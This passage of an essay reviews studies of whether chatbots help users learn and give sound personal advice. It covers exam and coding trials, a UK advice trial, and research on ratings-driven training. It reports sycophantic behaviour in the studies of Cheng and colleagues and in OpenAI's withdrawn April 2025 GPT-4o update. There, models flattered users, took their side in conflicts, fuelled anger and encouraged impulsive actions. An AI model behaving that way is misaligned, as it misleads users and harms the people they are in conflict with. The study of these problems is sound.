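In a much larger trial, satisfaction also did not rise with learning. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors built AI tools for their own courses, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients to interview. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes and randomised when each class received its tools. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59), while satisfaction in course evaluations changed by −0.11 (−0.31 to 0.10). Those evaluations are an imprecise measure of the AI because they cover the whole course, including the instructor, but a university that judged the tools by them would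 have had no reason to keep them.

Chatbots can also teach with little special design. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate courses, before and after they spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. People with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and about as much as people with human tutors. Because the videos were unrelated to the test, some of the gain over that group may come from an hour's practice of any kind.

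### Training on what students remember

Developers can use measured benefit to users to train models as well as to evaluate them. Before Planorama, Balepur and colleagues (2024), in *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"*, tried this with mnemonics for difficult English words. One mnemonic links "benevolent" to "benefit", because a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. Their model, SMART, was Llama 2 fine-tuned on 889 mnemonics from a website where users post and vote on them.

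SMART wrote two mnemonics for each word, and 45 students studied the words in a flashcard app over three months. A student who typed a wrong definition saw one of the two mnemonics and rated it from 1 to 5. The card stayed in the pile until the student got it right, and the app counted the turns this took. After a correct answer, the student saw both mnemonics and voted for the one they thought would help them learn best. The researchers therefore had ratings, votes and a measure of learning for the same mnemonics.

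Students needed fewer turns with the higher-rated mnemonic in 51% of 73 pairs, and with the mnemonic that got more votes in 41% of 59 pairs. Both 95% intervals (about 39% to 62% and 28% to 53%) include the 50% expected by chance. Individual students' ratings were also almost unrelated to how many turns they needed (*r* = −0.06).

Balepur and colleagues conclude that students can't predict what will help them learn. They may be right, but their measure of learning, the number of turns, was as noisy as Planorama's. Each comparison rested on an average of 3.57 responses, and the number of turns also depends on the word's difficulty and the student's memory. Low agreement between this measure and students' judgments is therefore weak evidence that the students judged badly. The measure also covers only learning within one study session, not what students remembered a week later.

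To combine the three signals, the researchers assumed that each mnemonic has a hidden effectiveness *θ* between 0 and 1, which influences votes, ratings and turns alike. For turns, the chance *p* of a correct answer on any one try, and the chance that the first correct answer comes on try *t*, are

$$p = \sigma(\alpha\theta + \beta) \qquad P(t) = (1-p)^{t-1}\,p$$

so a student needs 1/*p* tries on average. If *p* is 0.5 with one mnemonic and 0.25 with the other, students need two tries with the first and four with the second. Similar formulas connect *θ* to the votes and the ratings. A Bayesian model then estimates every *θ* from all the data together, and the mnemonic with the higher value becomes the preferred one for DPO. Suppose a pair is tied on votes, but students need two tries with mnemonic A and four with B. Vote-based training would discard the pair, while the combined method can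 use it with A as the winner.

The finding that liking and learning disagree casts doubt on the method's assumption that both reflect a single quality. The formula also allows *α* to be positive or negative, so students may not learn faster from a mnemonic with a higher *θ*. If turns conflict with votes, the turns can have almost no weight in the model.

GPT-4 compared mnemonics for 500 new words and preferred those from the model trained on the combined signal 28% of the time and those from a model trained on votes alone 18% of the time, with ties for the rest. But the combined signal had supplied 129 extra training pairs on top of 348, mostly by breaking ties. When both models trained on the same pairs, GPT-4 preferred the combined-signal model's mnemonics 19% of the time and the votes-only model's 21%. The improvement therefore seems to have come from more data rather than better labels.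 Two experts rated SMART's mnemonics about as good as GPT-4's, though a professional writer's were better than either.

None of these tests measured learning. They used GPT-4 to stand in for students' votes, which the study had found to be an inadequate signal. SMART shows how to put a measured benefit into preference training, but it is unknown whether students learn faster from the resulting mnemonics. Researchers could easily test this by giving students mnemonics from both models at random, counting the turns they need, and quizzing them a week later.

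Balepur and colleagues had a good reason to keep the votes. Bizarre or offensive mnemonics can be very memorable, so a model trained only on learning outcomes might produce more of them.

### Good moves that did not carry over

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used board games to measure how much people retain after help from a strong assistant. In the October 2026 study, novices played the end of a game of Othello, in which the player with more of the 64 discs wins, and then played two similar endings without AI. In the first game, 111 people could consult GPT-5.5, which the researchers had given the best next move every time. Another 100 people had no AI in any game.

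With the assistant, people finished with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for the group without it. In the later games, the difference was 0.25 discs (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09). In standard deviations, the interval is about −0.19 to 0.35, which includes a gain as large as the one Contractor and Reyes found and, at its lower end, the loss found in Turkey. Most of the assisted advantage disappeared, but the assistant may still have taught people something.

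Participants' ratings of their own success after the later games correlated with the number of discs they actually had at 0.41 (0.41 among people who had used AI and 0.43 among the others), a stronger correlation than in most of the studies so far. Yet the people who had used AI rated themselves higher than the control group did (2.95 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale, *p* = 0.007), although the two groups had played about equally well. So ratings can correlate with results within each group and still mislead a developer who compares the groups.

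People who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31). Those who often asked for the next move got more discs in the assisted game and fewer later. Those who often explained their thinking to the assistant did no better in the assisted game but did better later. These are only associations, and people who explain their thinking may study the board carefully anyway.

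One player asked "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times. This player narrowly won the assisted game with 33 discs, then averaged 24 alone. Another player asked about principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones. This second player lost the assisted game badly, with 19 discs, but then averaged 36 alone, tied for the best unassisted result in the study. The second player wanted to know the best move and a general strategy, and called the assistant unhelpful because it mostly just said to think about limiting the opponent's options. Training on that feedback could make the assistant less likely to have the kind of conversation that preceded the best unassisted play.

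### Programmers learning a new library

In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar code. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without a GPT-4o assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the programmers had used before. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

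The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17. With only 26 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference is about 4 to 27 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own.

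The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, which is not a significant difference (*p* = 0.391). The 35-minute limit probably hid some of AI's advantage in speed, because four people without AI ran out of time, while everyone with it finished both tasks. The group without AI reported learning more, so these programmers seem to have had some sense of the effect on learning, unlike the developers in METR's 2025 trial, who misjudged their speed.

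Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
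| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and were nearly as quick as those who delegated everything. But the groups are tiny, and better programmers may ask better questions, so the table doesn't show that making everyone ask about concepts would close the gap.

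Keeping the control group away from AI was difficult. On the first recruitment platform the researchers tried, 35% of pilot participants used AI when they weren't supposed to, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then switched platforms and used screen recordings to check compliance.

### When users only want the task done

The researchers told the programmers to work as fast as possible, then tested them on how much they had learned. The four who had AI write everything were the fastest, so they did well by the instructions they were given. Many people who use AI at work also prioritize speed. Sungu, one of the researchers on the Turkish study, told Tech & Learning that professionals want to deliver the task, while teachers care about what the student has learned.

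Education researchers distinguish instrumental help-seeking, where people ask for just enough help to carry on alone, from executive help-seeking, where they want someone to do the task for them. The traveller with the delayed flight usually wants executive help. They may never make another claim, so testing them on airline rules a week later would count good help as a failure.

Even someone who only wants results may gain from learning if the task comes up often. Suppose a task takes 25 minutes by hand the first time and 10 minutes each time after that. With AI it always takes 15 minutes. Over *n* tasks, working by hand takes 25 + 10(*n* − 1) minutes and using AI takes 15*n*. The totals are equal after three tasks, and from the fourth task on, the person who learned has spent less time overall. If AI takes only 5 minutes per task, working by hand is always slower, so saving time is no longer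 a reason to learn.

Another reason to learn is to check the model's work. Shen and Tamkin argue that people need skills to catch AI's mistakes, as do Bastani and colleagues, so the gap on debugging questions is worrying. How much this matters depends on the task. The traveller doesn't need to know any law to see whether the money arrives, but a programmer may not notice a security flaw that the tests don't cover.

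Users who want to learn and users who only want the task done can make the same request. "Solve this equation" might come from a student revising for an exam or from a parent checking homework, and hints that suit the student would annoy the parent. Researchers can deal with this by asking participants what they want before assigning them to groups. The main outcome is then the unassisted test for those who want to learn and the finished task for those who don't.

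## Personal advice: whether people follow it and whether it does them good

Researchers can give a student who has practised with a chatbot an exam to take without it, but they have no answer key for a question such as whether to apologise to a sister, and the person asking wants, roughly, a better life. They therefore record other outcomes, such as whether people followed the advice, how they felt some weeks later, or whether they became more willing to repair a relationship.

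Whether people follow advice, their well-being afterwards and their willingness to apologise can all be misleading measures of whether the advice did them good. People can follow bad advice as readily as good advice. Well-being also depends on sleep, money and work, so one good decision may hardly change it, and some good decisions, such as leaving a marriage, make people feel worse for months. Willingness to apologise is a good sign only in someone who has done something wrong.

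### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports results for 2,302 UK adults from a trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran in July 2025. Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o. The model's instructions varied across these groups in whether they stressed safety, asked for specific actions, and included the participant's personal details and survey answers. The ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

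About 95% of participants returned for a second survey two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, whose members had chatted about hobbies and hadn't come for advice, 59.5% said they had followed the model's suggestions. Giving the model personal details raised the share of people who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, with an interval for the difference of about 0.2 to 8 percentage points.

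Nobody checked these reports of behaviour, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember or say what they think researchers want to hear. Some participants would have done the same without the advice, since a person who asks about back pain may already be planning to see a doctor. To measure how many, the trial would have needed a group that thought about their problem for 20 minutes without a chatbot.

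People reported following advice on serious matters almost as often as on trivial ones. Of those who called their problem very severe, 62% said they followed the advice, and the rate was also above 60% for advice that a model judge rated as high-stakes. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. This would be a problem if the advice were often bad, but people with serious problems had good reason to follow it if it was mostly sound.

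It is hard to say how sound the advice was. The researchers hired licensed clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to grade examples of advice from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). Agreement between graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the subject. The researchers then dropped the graders who agreed least with others and the examples that caused the most disagreement, and trained a model on the rest. The model separated safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy, but the test left out many cases the professionals found hard.

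During the trial, this model checked every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that it flagged. After reviewing the flagged replies by hand, the researchers concluded that 0.09% of all replies might have been harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these replies. People who use an ordinary chatbot don't have this filter.

### A drop or a boost in well-being

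Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being with a single score that combined ten questionnaires on subjects such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life. The table shows how the change in this score differed between people who got advice and people who chatted about hobbies.

| Time of measurement | All advice groups compared with control (95% interval) | Personalised advice compared with control (95% interval) |
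|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

Personalised advice did slightly better than non-personalised advice at follow-up, by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08), but no better than talking about hobbies. About 6% to 8% of people in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety over the period, and the rate was much the same with or without advice.

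Accounts of the short-term effect on well-being differ because they use different comparisons. Luettgau and colleagues write in the paper's summary that advice "temporarily reduced well-being", while Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* quotes them as saying that conversations temporarily boosted it. Both statements are in the paper's November 2025 text. The reduction is relative to the control group, and the boost is relative to how people felt before they started. Both statements are true if well-being rose in both groups but rose less among people who discussed a problem. However, the researchers also write that discussing a problem "initially even made people feel worse", which is a stronger claim than a smaller rise.

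The institute has since enlarged the trial to 6,474 people and added Llama-3.3-70B and the newer Gemini 3 Pro. According to Yamashita (2026), in a report for the Japanese news site ITmedia, 75% to 79% of people who discussed a problem followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the control group. As before, well-being was lower in the advice groups straight after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Studio Pahoo (2026), a personal website summarising the enlarged trial, describes a brief rise in well-being in both groups, which supports the reading above. The result therefore doesn't seem to be specific to GPT-4o.

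It is fairly well established that the advice had no lasting advantage on average. If the well-being score is roughly in standard deviations, the interval in the first trial rules out an average benefit of more than about 0.04 over chatting about hobbies. But the advice could still have helped some people. If it solved a real problem for one person in ten and raised that person's well-being by 0.3 standard deviations, the average would rise by only 0.03, which the trial couldn't distinguish from zero. Some advice, such as how to change jobs or mend a marriage, may also take longer than two or three weeks to help.

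Because every participant talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether advice is better than no conversation. It also can't show what repeated conversations do, or how people in a crisis would fare.

The follow-up survey also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies (0.98 points, compared with 1.00). Without that comparison, a developer might conclude that the advice worked. People who followed the advice also improved more on the well-being score, by 0.11 in the advice groups and 0.17 in the control group. People who are ready to make changes may both follow suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestions are.

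### Advice that takes the user's side

When people ask for advice, chatbots may also please them by saying they have done nothing wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026) that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In their three experiments, with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

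The preprint that Cheng and colleagues (2025) released the previous October explains how they measured agreement. A model judge sorted each reply by whether it explicitly endorsed what the user had done, explicitly declined to endorse it, or did neither. The endorsement rate leaves out replies that did neither:

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that affirm the action}}{\text{replies that affirm it} + \text{replies that do not}}$$

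Cheng and colleagues calculated this rate for three sets of text:

- For 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' rate was "47% higher" than the human rate of 39%. The text leaves it unclear whether this means about 57% or 86%.
- They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Voters had found the author at fault in every one, but the models sided with the author in 51% of cases on average.
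- For 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone, the average rate was 47%.

The last figure can make endorsement seem more common than it was, because it leaves out replies that took no explicit position. For a typical model, only about 1,430 of the 6,560 replies took one, so roughly one reply in ten explicitly endorsed the action. But a neutral reply can still encourage someone, for example by giving practical tips without questioning the plan, and Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they counted implicit endorsement. The human judgements used for comparison are also an imperfect standard, because Reddit voters hear one side of a story and, according to Cheng and colleagues, their judgements probably reflect American norms.

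The preprint covers two of the experiments, both preregistered. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be wrong, then imagined being the narrator. They read a reply that either affirmed the narrator's actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that was either flattering or not. The flattering model affirmed users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

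| Effect of the flattering model (scale of 1 to 7) | Imagined conflict (95% interval) | Own conflict (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

The effects on people's views of their own conflicts were smaller, probably because they knew much more about what had happened. Participants in both experiments also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. For people's own conflicts, the interval for quality implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve and we pick one user of each model at random, the user of the flattering model would give the higher rating about 59% of the time.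 A developer choosing between the two models by ratings would pick the flattering one.

"Willingness to repair" means intending to apologise, put things right or change one's own conduct, and "return" means intending to use the model again. None of these outcomes measures what people went on to do. Intentions are somewhat informative, since people in the UK trial who said they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. But the trial relied on their own accounts of this, and apologising is harder than most of what a chatbot suggests.

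It is also unclear how much of the difference was due to flattery. Both experiments compared a model that took the user's side with one that didn't, and neither had a group that received no advice. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison reply told people they were wrong, so part of the two-point gap may come from criticism lowering people's opinion of themselves. This matters for the claim that flattery makes people worse than they would have been on their own, though not for a developer choosing between the two models.

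Whether less willingness to apologise is harmful depends on who was at fault. Reddit users had given a clear verdict on the imagined conflicts, but when Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their own conflicts, they requested ambiguous ones with fairly low stakes, so some participants were probably in the right. Talking those people out of an unnecessary apology might have helped them. Still, a model that affirms nearly everyone can't be distinguishing between people who should apologise and people who shouldn't. In an exploratory analysis, the affirming model's replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

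### A ChatGPT update that users liked

A version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

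OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small share of users who received it in live comparisons seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results. It released the model on the basis of those results, and later called this the wrong decision.

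Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and tendency to deceive, even when its metrics were good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to trying models early. It said it had learned that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

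This case shows that Cheng and colleagues' concern about ratings applies to real products, but not how often the problem occurs. OpenAI didn't publish the results of the live comparisons, and it had changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal. We also hear about expert testers' doubts mainly when they turn out to be right. If testers often feel uneasy about models that go on to serve people well, following their instincts every time would hold back good models.

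### Weeks of use

One conversation may do little good or harm, but daily use over a month could do more. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested this with 981 people over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, and asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports 31,857 conversations, slightly more than one per person per day.

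The outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and socialized less at the end, whatever they had talked about.

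That pattern doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, and lonely people may talk to it more. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but had no group without a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) has a similar limit. After a month in this experiment, participants who discussed emotional issues with AI had marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). Single conversations had no such effect.

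Taking the chatbot away from some people gives better evidence about cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, *p* = 0.03), and those who took it spent more time socialising and met more people in person. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Most participants mainly used AI for productivity, so it may have contributed to loneliness less by giving bad advice than by replacing conversations with other people.

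The evidence for this is modest. Participants knew which group they were in, and people told to give up AI may make a point of seeing friends. The reduction in loneliness was, if anything, larger two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16, *p* = 0.02). This would be odd if AI use itself made people lonely, but it could happen if they had made or revived friendships during the break. None of this would show up in a rating of a chatbot's reply, because someone who gets excellent help with a cover letter has no reason to rate it lower just because they would otherwise have asked a friend.

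Chatbots can also be designed to strengthen people's ties with others. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students. Compared with the control group, students offered the app became less lonely (*β* = −0.03, *p* = 0.038) and felt a stronger sense of belonging (*β* = 0.04, *p* = 0.030), though both effects were tiny. The analysis included everyone, however little they had used the app, so people who used it a lot may have gained more. These effects are the opposite of those found with heavy general use of chatbots, so that harm doesn't seem inevitable.

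Users' opinions of a chatbot also change as they keep using it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a model about relationships every day for five days. Some used a model that had access to their earlier conversations or their answers to a long survey, while others used one that had no information about them. How competent, useful and close the model seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A rating from someone's first conversation may therefore be a poor guide to their opinion a few days later, even if the model stays the same.

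### Whose standard counts

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her brother. The chatbot takes her side, and she rates it five out of five. A researcher finds that she has become less willing to reconcile with him and records this as harm. She might object that she wanted some distance from her brother and that the chatbot helped her get it.

There is a good case for accepting her judgement. She knows years of family history that she never typed into the chat, and she will have to live with the result. The researcher's scale also contains value judgements that people in her position may reasonably reject, such as that repairing relationships is usually good. Professionals can't settle the matter if, as in the UK trial, they hardly agree about which advice is harmful. And if a company trains its model to make people happier by a psychologist's definition, it imposes that definition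 on everyone who uses the model. Balepur and colleagues had the same worry about plans that work but that people dislike.

Someone who asks for advice may want something other than well-being. A man who asks how to care for his dying father may choose months of exhaustion and never regret it. He would score lower on a well-being questionnaire after advice that helped him do this than after advice to hire a nurse and take a holiday.

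One can distrust immediate ratings without overruling the user's values. The woman rated the conversation while it was still influencing her, and she had heard only from an adviser who agreed with her. If she had known that the chatbot took almost everyone's side, she might have given its support less weight. Many people who ask whether they were wrong want an honest answer, so when they rate flattery highly, they are mistaken about whether they got what they asked for.

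Judgements made later, or with more information, avoid some of these problems. But unlike someone who bought a television in the shopping study, a person who asked for advice about a quarrel may never learn a fact that corrects their first rating. If the chatbot convinced the woman that her brother was unreasonable, she may read his silence as further proof and rate the advice even higher a month later. People also tend to grow content with their choices. A philosopher might instead ask what she would want if she were calm and fully informed, but researchers would have to decide what full information includes, and could easily build their own opinions into the answer.

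The UK trial's results don't show a conflict between users and experts, although the trial is sometimes described as a case in which people liked advice that did nothing for them. The well-being questionnaires record people's own reports of how they feel. When the researchers asked directly whether the advice had made people feel better, the advice groups' answers were no more favourable than the control group's. Both kinds of self-report led to the same conclusion when compared with the control group's. The comparison was needed because individuals couldn't know how they would have felt after talking about gardening instead.

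This suggests that part of the dispute comes from combining two questions. It is mostly up to users what counts as a better life, but they have no special insight into whether a conversation with a chatbot caused them to get closer to it, just as METR's developers couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster. As with learning, researchers could ask people beforehand what they want, such as to calm down, make a decision or hear honestly whether they were at fault, and then compare randomly assigned groups on that goal some weeks later.

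Even then, when the advice affects someone else, that person's standard counts too. The woman can decide that she is better off without her brother, but she can't decide the same for him. Cheng and colleagues asked only one side of each conflict. With both people's consent, a study could also ask the brother whether she had been in touch, which would give evidence of whether she apologised and not just whether she intended to.
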